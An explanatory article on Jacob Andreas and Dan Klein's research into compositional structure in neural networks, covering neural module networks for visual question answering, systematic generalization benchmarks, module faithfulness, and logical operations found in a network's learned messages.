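# Jacob Andreas and Dan Klein on compositional structure in neural networks

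## Compositional meaning and two ways to study it in a network

Between 2015 and 2017, Jacob Andreas and Dan Klein, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, worked with several colleagues on how the structure of language relates to the internal workings of neural networks, programs that learn a task by adjusting large numbers of numerical weights. The parts of a sentence contribute to its meaning in a regular way, but networks compute with long lists of numbers in which no such parts are visible. To study this mismatch, Andreas and Klein built networks whose layout follows the grammar of a question. They also looked for operations resembling "not", "and" and "or" in a network trained without any language.

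This regularity in language is called compositionality. In the standard definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents together determine what the expression means. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) give the example "Is there a red shape above a circle?" in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*. Anyone who knows the words and the grammar can answer this question about a picture they have never seen. The grammar matters as much as the words, since "a circle above a red shape" uses the same words to describe a different arrangement.

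In natural language, words do not always contribute to the meaning of a larger expression in the same way. A trenchcoat is a coat, but a turncoat isn't. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) test language models on cases like these in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*. Opponents of compositionality also point to expressions whose meaning seems to depend on the speaker's intentions or the setting. Most contemporary work in semantics still assumes compositionality because it helps explain how people understand sentences they have never encountered before.

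### What a phrase picks out

Looking for meaning inside a machine requires a definition of meaning that does not rely on intuition. The simplest candidate is denotation, which is whatever an expression picks out in a given situation. Suppose a picture shows four objects in a two-by-two grid, with a red square above a green circle on the left and a blue triangle above a red circle on the right. "Red" picks out the red square and the red circle. "Above a circle", if it means directly above, picks out the square and the triangle. Only the red square is in both sets, so the answer to "Is there a red shape above a circle?" is yes. The answer to "Is there a circle above a red shape?" is no, because the only object above a red shape is the blue triangle.

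Denotation in one picture is too coarse, however. In this grid "square" also picks out the red square and nothing else, and so does "thing in the upper left corner". Nobody would call the three phrases synonyms. They come apart once the top row changes and the two circles stay where they are:

| Top row, left to right | "red shape above a circle" | "square" | "thing in the upper left corner" |
|---|---|---|---|
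| red square, blue triangle | red square | red square | red square |
| red triangle, blue square | red triangle | blue square | red triangle |
| blue triangle, red square | red square | red square | blue triangle |

Each column is a small piece of a truth-conditional meaning, which describes an expression by what it picks out, or whether it is true, across many possible situations. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked out a version of this idea in 1947. He used the term "intension" for the rule that maps each possible situation to what an expression picks out in it. Two logically equivalent phrases agree in every possible row. Agreement in the available rows is weaker evidence of equivalence, but it gets stronger as rows are added.

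On this picture, logical words are operations on columns. "Not" replaces the set in each cell with all the other objects in that scene, "and" keeps the objects two columns share, and "or" combines the objects in both. Anything that sorts objects into chosen and unchosen can fill a column, including the output of a neural network. Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, rely on this to compare a network's internal messages with English phrases. They also explain that a single scene is not enough, because any two players who succeed at identifying the same objects agree in the scene where they started, whatever their messages mean.

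### The challenge of 1988

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the cognitive scientists Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were the wrong kind of theory for explaining compositional thought. They observed that native speakers who can say in English that John loves the girl also know how to say that the girl loves John. They called this property systematicity. Someone who had memorized a phrase book could easily lack it, because any page of a phrase book can be learned without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought systematicity held well beyond language. An animal without it might learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle, yet never manage the reverse. They were prepared to bet that such gaps are not common in animals, though they allowed for exceptions, such as a special response to the shape of a predator.

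Their explanation was that the two thoughts about John and the girl consist of the same parts in different positions, so a mind able to form one already has what it needs for the other. Networks need not work that way. Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss a proposal of the time in which "John as the one who loves" and "John as the one loved" are two separate primitive features. These features are as unrelated to each other as either is to "has a handle", so a network could have one without the other. They allowed that a network might serve as the hardware on which a symbol-using mind runs, but they held that it left systematicity unexplained when taken as an account of thinking itself.

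Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language with exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, where R is some relation between a and b. A network could store the four as a list and never make a mistake. But the list would not explain why every speaker of the language has all four sentences and never just three. On this reading, a perfect test score does not meet the systematicity challenge, which is to explain why such gaps never occur.

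Goodale and Mascarenhas apply the point to the psychologist Brenden Lake and the linguist Marco Baroni, who claimed in 2023 to have met the challenge. Lake and Baroni trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on a large family of tiny artificial languages in which made-up words stand for coloured discs or for ways of rearranging them. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the trained network struggled with rules only slightly outside its training range and behaved inconsistently on many problems inside it. Those failures are evidence against one training method, but they reveal little about large language models in general. The complaint about explanation would stand even if the network had scored perfectly. An engineer may fairly set it aside, because a system that handles every new combination is useful whether or not anybody knows why, but this is harder to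 justify when someone has to predict where the system will fail.

Machine-learning researchers have mostly studied the behavioural side, which they call systematic generalization, meaning the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts correctly. Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) give an example in *Systematic Generalization*: "Is there a cup on the table" is a common question and "is there a violin under the car" is a very rare one, but a person can answer both equally easily.

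Behaviour can overstate or understate what a system represents, though, so researchers can't reliably infer one from the other. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, point out that Fodor and Pylyshyn argued about systematic representations, while most benchmarks measure systematic behaviour. They cite animal studies in which some animals passed tests of the concepts "same" and "different" by responding to how much variety a display contained, without grasping the relation. Dhar and colleagues report the opposite gap in open language models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. A simple classifier could predict from the models' internal states, better than chance, whether an adjective-noun inference was valid, but the models' own answers were erratic, and on some tests the larger versions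 did worse.

### What there is to look at inside

A representation is the list of numbers, or vector, that a network computes internally for an input. Researchers also call it an activation or a hidden state. An encoder is the part of a network that turns an input into this vector, and a decoder is the part that turns the vector into an output. In the network that Andreas and Klein studied in 2017, the encoder passed the decoder a vector of 64 numbers.

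A linear operator is a fixed matrix that turns one vector into another by multiplication. For example, one matrix flips the sign of every entry, so that (3, −1) becomes (−3, 1). The same matrix applies to every vector. If one matrix turned the vector for "red" into the vector for "not red", and did the same for "square" and for phrases it had not been fitted to, then negation would be a single reusable operation in that network rather than a separate memorized fact for each phrase.

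In visual question answering, a system answers a question about an image. Bahdanau and colleagues note that when the question is yes-or-no, this amounts to judging whether a sentence is true of a scene. Many systems for this task compute an attention map, a grid of weights for how much each region of the image matters at a given step. For "red" in the picture above, a good map would have high weights over the red square and the red circle and low weights elsewhere. Andreas (2018) observes in *Learning from Language* that such a map corresponds roughly to a denotation, except that its weights vary by degree, whereas in logic an object is either in the set or not.

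Saying that a vector means "red", or that a component finds circles, explains the network in a way that can sound right but be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the usual terms for this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes, and plausibility is how convincing people find it.

Jacovi and Goldberg invent a system to show that people can approve of explanations that aren't faithful. It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. Human approval therefore cannot measure faithfulness. A test has to involve the network itself, for example by deleting the words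 that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the answer changes. They also think strict faithfulness is practically unattainable because any explanation simplifies, and they would rather ask how faithful an explanation is and for which inputs.

The problem remains even though explanations have become more fluent. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) examine a method in which one copy of a language model describes an activation in English and another copy rebuilds the activation from the description. A good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to single out that activation, as a licence plate singles out a car, but not that the text correctly describes what the activation does.

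### From logical forms to networks

In the earlier paper *Learning Dependency-Based Compositional Semantics*, Liang, Jordan and Klein (2011) built a system that answered questions about United States geography. It translated each question into a logical form, an expression a computer can evaluate, and got the answer by evaluating that form against a database they called a "world". In this world, the symbol for "state" denotes the set of states, and the symbol for location denotes a set of pairs such as (San Francisco, California). The logical forms were trees designed to parallel the sentence's grammatical tree.

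Systems of this kind had usually learned from questions that experts had laboriously paired with the correct logical forms. Liang and colleagues supplied only questions and their answers. Their program searched for logical forms that produced the right answer, adjusted its scoring to favour those forms, and searched again. On the standard geography benchmark, it outperformed systems trained on the experts' annotations.

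The system still needed a person to specify beforehand that the world contains states and rivers and that one place can border another, and a photograph comes with no such list. Andreas addressed this limitation in his dissertation, with Klein chairing the committee. He wanted to learn the perceptual part jointly with the language part, and to use language to determine how the pieces should fit together.

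Andreas's central claim applies to families of problems whose solutions all consist of a few reusable primitive functions, combined in a way that mirrors the language describing each problem. For these problems, he argues, it helps to build that structure into the model explicitly. The right primitives, in his view, are the ones people have words for, and the right ways of combining them are those linguists already use in formal representations of meaning. For example, finding a red thing and finding a circle would be primitives, and the grammar of the question would determine what to do with the results. The claim doesn't cover problems that lack this structure or specify which problems have it.

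The dissertation also raises the converse question of whether the same structure develops spontaneously in ordinary networks that solve such problems without help from language. Evidence on one question is easy to mistake for evidence on the other. A neural module network, the design that Andreas and colleagues introduced in 2015, imposes compositional structure. Software analyses the grammar of the question the network must answer, then uses that analysis to choose which small networks, or modules, to connect and in what order. If the assembled network answers well, the imposed structure was useful, or at least harmless, but this does not show that a network would develop that structure without having it imposed.

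Even in a module network, the designers specify only how the modules are connected. Each module acquires its role through training, so the label "red" is a prediction about what that module will learn to do. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the claim that a model is interpretable by design needs the same testing as any other explanation.

In their 2017 paper, Andreas and Klein look for structure that they did not design into the network. They trained the network on a reference game, in which a speaker must help a listener pick out certain target objects, and used human phrases only afterwards, to measure that structure. The task may still have supplied part of the logic, because the targets had the same form as those in a collection of human descriptions, some of which use "not" and "or".

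Fodor and Pylyshyn could have accepted a module network fairly easily, because its neural parts carry out a symbolic plan, which is close to the role they had proposed for networks. Logical operations that emerge in an ordinary network would be harder for them to accept, though they could still ask why the operations had to emerge.

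## 2015 to 2021: networks assembled from the structure of a question

In 2015, Andreas and colleagues built the neural module network, which has a different structure for different questions but reuses modules across them. "Where is the dog?" and "What color is the dog?" produce different networks, but both contain the same module for finding dogs.

### From a question to a layout

Assembling a network starts with the Stanford Parser, an existing program that works out the grammatical relations between the words in the question. Simple rules then keep the part of the sentence closest to the question word, drop words such as "the", and reduce the rest to dictionary forms. For example, the rules shorten "What color is the truck" to `color(truck)` and turn a question about whether any circle has a square beside it into `is(circle, next-to(square))`.

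This nested expression already has the shape of the network. Each innermost word becomes a module that looks at the image. A word with something nested inside it becomes a module that works on the output of other modules, and the outermost word becomes the module that answers. In the 2015 system this conversion involved no learning. Five types of module were enough:

| Module type | Input | Output | Intended job, with an example |
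|---|---|---|---|
| attend | image | attention map | `attend[red]` puts high weights on red things |
| re-attend | attention map | attention map | `re-attend[above]` shifts the weights upward |
| combine | two attention maps | attention map | `combine[and]` keeps regions that are high in both maps |
| classify | image and attention map | probabilities over answers | `classify[color]` names the colour of the highlighted region |
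| measure | attention map | probabilities over answers | `measure[is]` judges whether anything is highlighted |

The word in square brackets selects the module's parameters, so `attend[red]` and `attend[dog]` perform the same kind of calculation with different numbers. An attend module compares a learned vector with the image features at every position and produces a map with high weights where the two match. A re-attend module is a small two-layer network that turns one whole map into another, and its design doesn't specify which way is up. The weights in a map don't have to add up to one. If they did, the total would be the same for a scene with no dogs as for a scene with five, and a measure module could neither count dogs nor detect their absence.

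### A worked example

The layout for "Is there a red shape above a circle?" is:

`measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], re-attend[above](attend[circle])))`

For the two-by-two picture used earlier, the modules might produce the following maps. These values are invented for illustration.

| Module | Top left (red square) | Top right (blue triangle) | Bottom left (green circle) | Bottom right (red circle) |
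|---|---|---|---|---|
| `attend[red]` | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| `attend[circle]` | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| `re-attend[above]`, applied to the circle map | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| `combine[and]` | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The re-attend module receives the circle map rather than the picture. It moves the high weights up a row, to the positions directly above a circle. In this example, `combine[and]` takes the smaller of the two weights at each position, so only the top left corner keeps a high weight. `measure[is]` detects that high weight and outputs yes.

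The question "Is there a circle above a red shape?" uses the same modules, but now `re-attend[above]` receives the red map. Its output is high only in the top right corner, where there is a triangle. The circle map is low there, so the combined map is low everywhere and the answer is no.

Because the maps are graded, the result can depart from logic. Andreas and colleagues show a trained network answering yes to "Is a red shape blue?" The network used the right layout, which finds red, finds blue, intersects the two maps, and checks whether anything is left. The intersection would be empty if the maps were sets of single-coloured shapes, but with graded maps, a moderate weight in both may have been enough to make the last module answer yes.

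### Training on answers alone

`attend[red]` acquires its function only through training, since its weights start out no better suited to red than to blue. Andreas and colleagues call the label "a notational convenience". Each training example consists of an image, a question and the correct answer. The assembled network outputs a probability for each possible answer, and training adjusts all its modules together to make the correct answer more probable.

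The red module learns to find red things because it is reused across questions. In a talk on the work, also titled *Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues pair the question above with "What color is the shape right of a circle?" The networks for both questions contain the same circle module with the same weights. Locating circles works for every question that uses the module. If it located squares instead, both networks would often give wrong answers, and it would be hard for the other modules to correct the mistake in every question at once.

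This pressure varies a great deal with the data. In the team's artificial dataset, SHAPES, 8 module instances appear in 164 different layouts. The photograph dataset required 1,995 instances, and training updated some of them far more often than others. A module for a rare word is trained on few questions, so it is under less pressure to learn its intended function.

### Results on shapes and photographs

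SHAPES contains 244 yes-or-no questions and 15,616 images of simple coloured shapes. The module network answered 90.6% correctly. A baseline that fed the image and the words into a single recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step, reached 65.3%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 63.0%.

Andreas and colleagues then removed from the training set every question that needed six modules. The network still answered 89.7% of six-module questions correctly, compared with 85.2% when the training set included such questions. The difference may be noise, since seeing fewer relevant examples is unlikely to help. But the modules did keep working in a longer arrangement than any they had been trained in.

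The network did not have to discover that arrangement, however, because SHAPES includes a correct parse for each question. Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017) explain in *Learning to Reason* that the original system used those parses even at test time. The experiment therefore tested whether learned parts still work when a reliable plan recombines them, not whether the system can work out what a longer question means, which is a broader ability.

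Photographs were much harder. The Visual Question Answering dataset, usually called VQA, has more than 200,000 images with questions written by people. The 2015 version of the work gives these accuracies on the "test-dev" portion:

| System | Accuracy on VQA test-dev |
|---|---|
| Modules alone | 42.7% |
| Recurrent network that reads only the question | 48.8% |
| Recurrent network with image and question | 53.7% |
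| Modules combined with a recurrent network that reads the question | 54.8% |

The modules alone did worse than a network that never saw the picture, partly because the parser discards so much of the question. "What is flying?" and "What are flying?" both become `what(fly)`, although one answer should be "kite" and the other "kites". A network that reads the whole question can also learn that bears are usually brown. Andreas and colleagues therefore added such a network, which made the system competitive. But the combined system beat the ordinary image-and-question network by only about one percentage point, so these figures are weak evidence that compositional structure helped on photographs.

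In a hand check of 50 questions, the parser correctly analysed 80 to 90% of the simple ones about object properties but often made mistakes on longer ones. For example, it reduced "Are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" to `be(people, likely)`, which leaves out the work day.

Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2016) published a revised version as *Neural Module Networks*. It renamed attend, re-attend and classify as find, transform and describe. According to Feng's course slides, it also merged the question-reading network with the modules before the final prediction, whereas the 2015 version averaged two separate predictions. The revised version scored 58.7% on VQA's "test-standard" portion, compared with 55.1% on the test set for the 2015 version.

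### Learning the layout

A fixed conversion from grammar to layout cannot recover from a misleading parse. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering*, introduced a dynamic neural module network that chooses among several layouts. The parser still supplies the pieces. An ordinary noun or verb becomes a find module, a name such as "Georgia" becomes a lookup module, and a phrase such as "in Georgia" becomes a lookup with a relation module on top. The program forms different subsets of these pieces, joins each subset with "and", and places a describing or measuring module at the top.

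A small network then scores each candidate layout from the question and from a list of the modules in the layout. If s(z) is the score of layout z for question x, the probability of choosing it is

p(z | x) = exp(s(z)) / Σ exp(s(z′)),

where the sum runs over all the candidates z′. Scoring is cheap but running a full network on an image is expensive, so during training the system samples one layout and runs only that one.

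Choosing a layout is an all-or-nothing step, so ordinary training can't pass a correction back through it. Andreas and colleagues used REINFORCE, a standard rule from reinforcement learning. It changes the scorer's weights in the direction

∇ log p(z | x) · log p(y | z, w),

where y is the correct answer and w is the image or database. The first factor is the direction that makes the sampled layout more likely. The second is never positive. If the assembled network gave the correct answer a probability of 0.9, the second factor is about −0.1, and if it gave only 0.1, the factor is about −2.3. Every update thus pushes the sampled layout down, but it pushes hardest on layouts that led to bad answers. Since the probabilities must sum to one, the better layouts gain over many samples.

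On VQA test-standard, the dynamic version reached 59.4%, against 58.7% for the fixed one. The candidate layouts for photographs were very simple, so the network had little to choose between. The gain was larger on questions about United States geography. An existing dataset had treated "What cities are in Texas?" and "Are there any cities in Texas?" as the same question. Andreas and colleagues made a version with quantifiers, in which the second question requires a yes or no. On this version, the dynamic network scored 42.9% and the fixed one 35.7%. The original dataset had only 263 examples, so each percentage point corresponds to two or three questions.

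In their talk on this system, also titled *Learning to compose neural networks for question answering*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues show two ways it could fail. When asked for some beaches in Florida, it answered "yes" because it had chosen a layout for an existence question. When asked which beach city there is in Florida, it chose a reasonable layout but returned nothing because a module behaved wrongly. Inspecting the layout makes this kind of diagnosis possible, provided that the modules normally do what their labels suggest.

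Hu and colleagues removed the parser at test time. Their end-to-end module network takes a question and generates a layout one module at a time, as a translation system generates a sentence word by word. Each module receives a weighted blend of the question's words instead of a fixed label. On SHAPES, the network scored 100% when trained to imitate expert layouts and 96.19% when trained without them.

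They also used CLEVR, a dataset of rendered three-dimensional scenes with long questions about objects, their properties and their positions. The new system reached 83.7% accuracy when it was trained first to imitate expert layouts and then with reinforcement learning, compared with 72.1% for the older module network given the same layouts. Without expert layouts it reached 69.0%, close to the 68.5% of a conventional attention network. The system could learn layouts, but on harder questions it needed expert examples first.

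### New combinations of familiar objects

None of these scores isolates systematic generalization, because test questions can resemble training questions in many ways. Bahdanau and colleagues designed the SQOOP dataset to remove most of those similarities. Each image contains five scattered letters and digits, and each question asks whether one character is left of, right of, above or below another. With 36 characters and four relations, there are 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, the training questions pair each first character with only one second character. A network might be trained on questions about A and B and about C and D, then tested on a question about A and D.

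Both characters are always in the image, so spotting them isn't enough. A network has to locate both and compare their positions, because the images also contain decoys that stand in the right relation to only one of them.

Bahdanau and colleagues compared module networks with general-purpose designs, including FiLM and MAC. FiLM uses the question to rescale image features at successive layers, and MAC repeats a single kind of processing unit that can focus on different words each time. On the hardest version, FiLM made errors on 34.7% of the test questions and MAC on 13.7%. MAC's figure is an average over 15 training runs that varied widely, and 3 of them generalized almost perfectly. In those 3 runs, separate units had come to focus on the two characters, although the design did not assign them these roles.

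A module network with a tree layout solved this version almost perfectly. Two modules each processed one character, and a third combined their outputs according to the relation. When Bahdanau and colleagues connected the same kind of modules in a chain, each passing its output to the next, performance on new pairs was barely better than chance. The chain had little difficulty when all the questions appeared in training. A modular network therefore generalized only if the connections between its modules matched the task.

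Bahdanau and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to arrange its modules in a tree rather than a chain, and found that the result depended heavily on the initial probability of the tree. With one type of module and an initial probability of 0.1, the network settled on the chain and got 47.5% of new questions wrong. With an initial probability of 0.5, it settled on the tree and got 0.8% wrong. A network with a different type of module, also starting at 0.5, never settled on either layout but still generalized fairly well.

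They also fixed the tree and let the modules learn which words to attend to, as in the system of Hu and colleagues. The average error was 27.2% on the hardest version, but 9 of 10 runs were nearly perfect once training paired each character with two others instead of one. This small increase in variety made the compositional solution much easier to find. With too little variety, a chain or a blurred division of words can fit the training answers as well as the tree does, so training doesn't strongly favor the tree.

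Tree networks were less accurate on a harder version of SQOOP. In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) showed only the two characters in the question, so each character appeared in training alongside just one other. Accuracy on new pairs fell from 99.8% to 84% for a tree network that used one shared module for every job, and from nearly 100% to 88.5% for one with a separate module for each job.

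On several other tasks, D'Amario and colleagues found that an intermediate degree of separation worked best, with one component for all colours, another for all shapes, and so on. Separation mattered most in the image encoder, which processes the picture before the usual modules run and which earlier systems had nearly always shared. On a version of CLEVR that swaps the colours of cubes and cylinders between training and testing, separate encoders for groups of related jobs raised accuracy on the swapped combinations from 73.2% to 77.3%, but lowered it on familiar ones from 98.0% to 94.4%. A plausible explanation for the gain is that a shared encoder can blend colour with shape before the modules can treat them separately.

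### Whether the modules do their named jobs

In all these experiments the score depended on the final answer. Hu and colleagues noticed that one module, which was supposed to find a red metallic object, also responded to the word "right", which belonged to a later step. They suggested that the module could use the word to search the left half of the image, since the network would later look to the right of whatever it found. This may be efficient, but a person reading "find the red metallic thing" in the layout would not expect it.

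In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020), Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues measured how common such mismatches are. They used NLVR2, a dataset in which a system judges whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. For 536 examples, experts drew boxes around the objects each module should select. The researchers gave the network correct layouts, so any mismatch had to come from the modules. They compared the modules' selections with the experts' boxes using F1, a score that penalizes both missed objects and wrong ones and is 1 for a perfect match.

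The network judged 71.2% of the sentences correctly, close to the 71.7% of an unstructured model. But its modules scored only 0.11 on what Subramanian and colleagues call module-wise faithfulness, which means that although the network's plan was readable, the modules mostly did not carry out the steps in it. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the modules had to choose from boxes proposed by an object detector, and these did not always fit.

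Training on answers alone allows this because the answer does not determine how the modules divide the work. For example, `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))` might be applied to a photograph with three dogs, two of them black. In the intended division, `find` selects three dogs, `filter` keeps two, and `count` returns 2. If `find` selects only the black dogs and `filter` passes them on unchanged, `count` still returns 2. A powerful `count` module with access to the image might also ignore the selections and count the black dogs itself, and the training signal would be the same in all three cases.

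Reusing modules should limit this, since a `find[dogs]` module that selects only black dogs will fail on a sentence about all the dogs. But the network in this study was built on a transformer, which mixes information from the whole sentence into the vector for each word. The vector for "dogs" in "black dogs" can therefore include information about "black", so `find` can behave differently in different sentences. In the 2015 design, `attend[dog]` had the same weights in every question, but an added network could bypass the modules and answer from the question alone.

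Subramanian and colleagues made three changes to keep each module to its intended job. Replacing the count module with a simpler one that had no access to the image raised faithfulness from 0.11 to 0.28. They also gave each module only its own part of the sentence, and trained find and filter beforehand on objects with known locations. Together the three changes raised faithfulness to 0.47, while accuracy fell from 71.2% to 68.7%. The gain in faithfulness was large and the loss of accuracy modest, but 0.47 is still only about half the upper bound. The find module did well on dogs, which are common in the data, and very badly on safety pins. Later systems in which language models write programs that call vision tools also rely on parts trained separately for their jobs.

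Subramanian and colleagues tested whether networks handle new combinations better when their modules are faithful, meaning that each does its proper job. On NLVR2, they used longer layouts and combinations of modules missing from training, and the least faithful network tended to generalize best. They found the opposite on DROP, a dataset of questions about written passages, where they trained a network on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested it on minimums and "less than". Training some intermediate modules directly, which had also made the network more faithful, raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3. That training also gave the network extra information about numbers and dates, so the gain can't be credited to faithfulness alone.

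## 2017 to 2020: logical operations found in a network's messages

Module networks follow a plan that a person can read, but networks that learn to communicate by exchanging vectors have no such plan, and it is unclear what their vectors mean. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) studied this problem with a driving game in which two cars have to reach their goals without colliding. Neither car can see the other, but at every step each sends the other a message vector of 64 numbers. The networks develop their code during training because it helps them drive. The messages might give exact coordinates or only signal when a car enters or leaves the intersection, and a person can't tell which by looking at the numbers. Andreas and colleagues named this kind of artificial language "neuralese". Researchers now also use the word for AI reasoning in vectors rather than words.

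### Translating by belief

A conventional translation system learns from pairs of sentences with the same meaning, but no such pairs exist for neuralese. One substitute would be to pick the phrase people use most often in the situations where the network sends a given vector. This favours phrases that are common in every situation. In a talk also titled *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein give "not sure" as an example of an uninformative phrase that this method could pick.

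Under their own criterion, a message and a phrase match if they give a listener the same belief about the speaker's situation. Let x_a be what the speaker observes, x_b what the listener observes, and z a message. The belief is a probability for each situation the speaker might be in:

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b)

The cost of translating z as z′ is then

q(z, z′) = E[ D_KL( β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b) ) ]

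D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two beliefs are identical and grows as they differ more. The average E gives more weight to situations in which speakers are likely to use both messages. Suppose a vector makes the listener 80% confident that the other car is going north rather than east. If "going north" would make the listener 90% confident, the divergence is about 0.04. If "in the intersection" would leave the listener at 50%, it is about 0.19. The translator scores every phrase on a fixed list and picks the one with the lowest score, here "going north".

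Matching beliefs doesn't always produce the best action. Andreas and colleagues give the example of a listener who must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match a hidden shape. The listener knows only the words "few" and "many" for the shape's number of sides. For a hexagon, "many" gives the listener a more accurate belief, but only "few" guarantees the right lever. They chose to match beliefs because they wanted people to understand the networks as well as cooperate with them.

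They also proved that translating this way lowers the expected reward by at most √(2D) if q is at most D, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the listener takes the best action given its belief. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality to limit the average gap between the two beliefs to √(D/2), and the loss is at most twice that gap. For D = 0.02 the loss is at most 0.2. At D = 0.5 the bound reaches 1, which is uninformative because rewards only range from 0 to 1. The proof covers an idealized game with one message and one action, which is much simpler than driving.

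In the driving game, Andreas and colleagues replayed recorded human players and translated their English messages for a network. Pairs earned an average reward of 1.54 with belief matching, 1.49 with direct translation based on frequency, and 1.35 with random translations. Two networks sharing a language earned 1.93. Belief matching had only a small advantage over direct translation, and pairs completed 67% of games with either method.

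The advantage was clearer in a game about identifying colours. A simulated English-speaking listener chose correctly 86% of the time from translated neuralese, compared with 72% under direct translation and 83% when the original speaker was human. The simulation agreed with real people on 83% of colour judgments, so these scores only approximate human understanding.

This translator treats every message as a single unit. It might translate one vector as "red" and another as "not red" without showing whether the two vectors are related.

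### A table of meaning for each message

Andreas and Klein looked for such relations in a simpler setting, a reference game that FitzGerald and colleagues introduced in 2013. The speaker sees 1 to 20 objects, some marked as targets, and the listener sees the same objects unmarked. The accompanying dataset, GENX, has 273 instances of the game and 4,170 human descriptions of the targets, each with a logical form.

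The network learned the game without these descriptions. Its encoder turned the scene and the marks into a message of 64 numbers, which its decoder used to accept or reject each object separately. After training on randomly generated scenes, the network was almost always right.

To find out what a message means, Andreas and Klein replayed the same message to the decoder in other scenes. The results form a table like those used earlier for phrases. In an invented example, the original scene contained a red circle, a green triangle and a blue square, and the targets were the circle and the triangle. A person might have described the targets as "everything but squares" or "everything but the blue shapes".

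| New scene | Decoder accepts | "everything but squares" | "everything but the blue shapes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| red square, blue circle, green triangle | blue circle, green triangle | blue circle, green triangle | red square, green triangle |
| blue triangle, red circle, green square | blue triangle, red circle | blue triangle, red circle | red circle, green square |
| yellow square, blue square, yellow circle | yellow square, yellow circle | yellow circle | yellow square, yellow circle |

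The message agrees with "everything but squares" on eight of the nine objects and in two of the three scenes, or "worlds". The full tables don't match, because a match requires agreement on every object.

Andreas and Klein compared the network's messages with the most frequent human description of the same targets. They also tried a "literal" theory, in which the decoder accepts only objects identical to one of the original targets, and one in which it guesses at random.

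| Theory of what the message means | Objects | Worlds | Full tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Literal | 74% | 27% | 5% |
| Human description | 92% | 63% | 35% |

For about a third of the messages, the human description predicted every decision in every sampled scene. The network therefore often made the same kind of generalization as people, although many different rules would have worked in the original scene.

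### Fitting "not", "or" and "and"

The tables also made it possible to collect related messages. If a vector f has the same table as "red" and a vector f′ has the same table as "not red", then f′ behaves as the negation of f. From many such pairs in the training data, Andreas and Klein fitted a single matrix N by least squares:

N = argmin Σ ‖Nf − f′‖²

This matrix minimizes the total squared distance between the transformed messages and the messages with the opposite meaning. They then multiplied messages from the test set by N and gave the results to the decoder in other scenes. If N works as "not", the decoder should accept exactly the objects it would have rejected with the original message.

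For "or" they collected triples in which f″ means "f or f′", and fitted a matrix M:

M = argmin Σ ‖Mf + Mf′ − f″‖²

Both arguments share the same M because "red or blue" means the same as "blue or red". Andreas and Klein fitted another matrix for "and" in the same way.

| Operation | Objects | Worlds | Full tables | Literal baseline (objects, worlds, tables) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 97% | 81% | 45% | 50%, 12%, 3% |
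| or | 92% | 54% | 19% | 58%, 9%, 1% |
| and | 90% | 56% | 37% | 81%, 19%, 1% |

Negation is the strongest result. When Andreas and Klein plotted the messages in two dimensions, N roughly mirrored them across a central point. The 90% for "and" is only nine points above the literal theory's 81%. The literal theory probably scores that high because few objects satisfy a description like "green squares", so rejecting most objects is usually right. The stricter measures show a much larger gain, from 19% to 56% of worlds. Andreas and Klein concluded that "and" and "or" have counterparts in the network's code, but that a linear operation doesn't capture them everywhere.

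The tests also started with messages whose tables already matched a logical form. The 97% figure for negation therefore applies to messages that behave like human phrases, and may not hold for the rest.

### Whether the operations fit together

Logical operations also have to work in combination. "Not not red" should mean "red", so applying N twice should restore the original meaning. Mirroring something twice restores it, but Andreas and Klein did not report testing whether N does the same. They left open what happens when operations apply to the results of other operations.

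Some algebra, which is not in their paper, shows why this matters. "Red or red" means "red". If every meaning had exactly one vector, Mf + Mf would have to equal f, so M would have to halve every message. If the messages span all 64 dimensions, M must then be half the identity matrix. "Red and red" also means "red", so the matrix for "and" would have to be the same. The network would then have the same vector for "red or square" and "red and square", and the decoder could not treat them differently.

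The solution is for many vectors to share a meaning. For example, a message could consist of three numbers. The decoder adds the first number if an object is red and the second if it is square, and accepts the object if the total exceeds the third number. "Red" is (1, 0, 0.75) and "square" is (0, 1, 0.75). Adding them gives (1, 1, 1.5), for which the decoder accepts only red squares, so plain addition works as "and". Halving the third number of each message before adding gives (1, 1, 0.75), which means "red or square". "Red and red" is (2, 0, 1.5), which is a different vector from "red" but selects the same objects.

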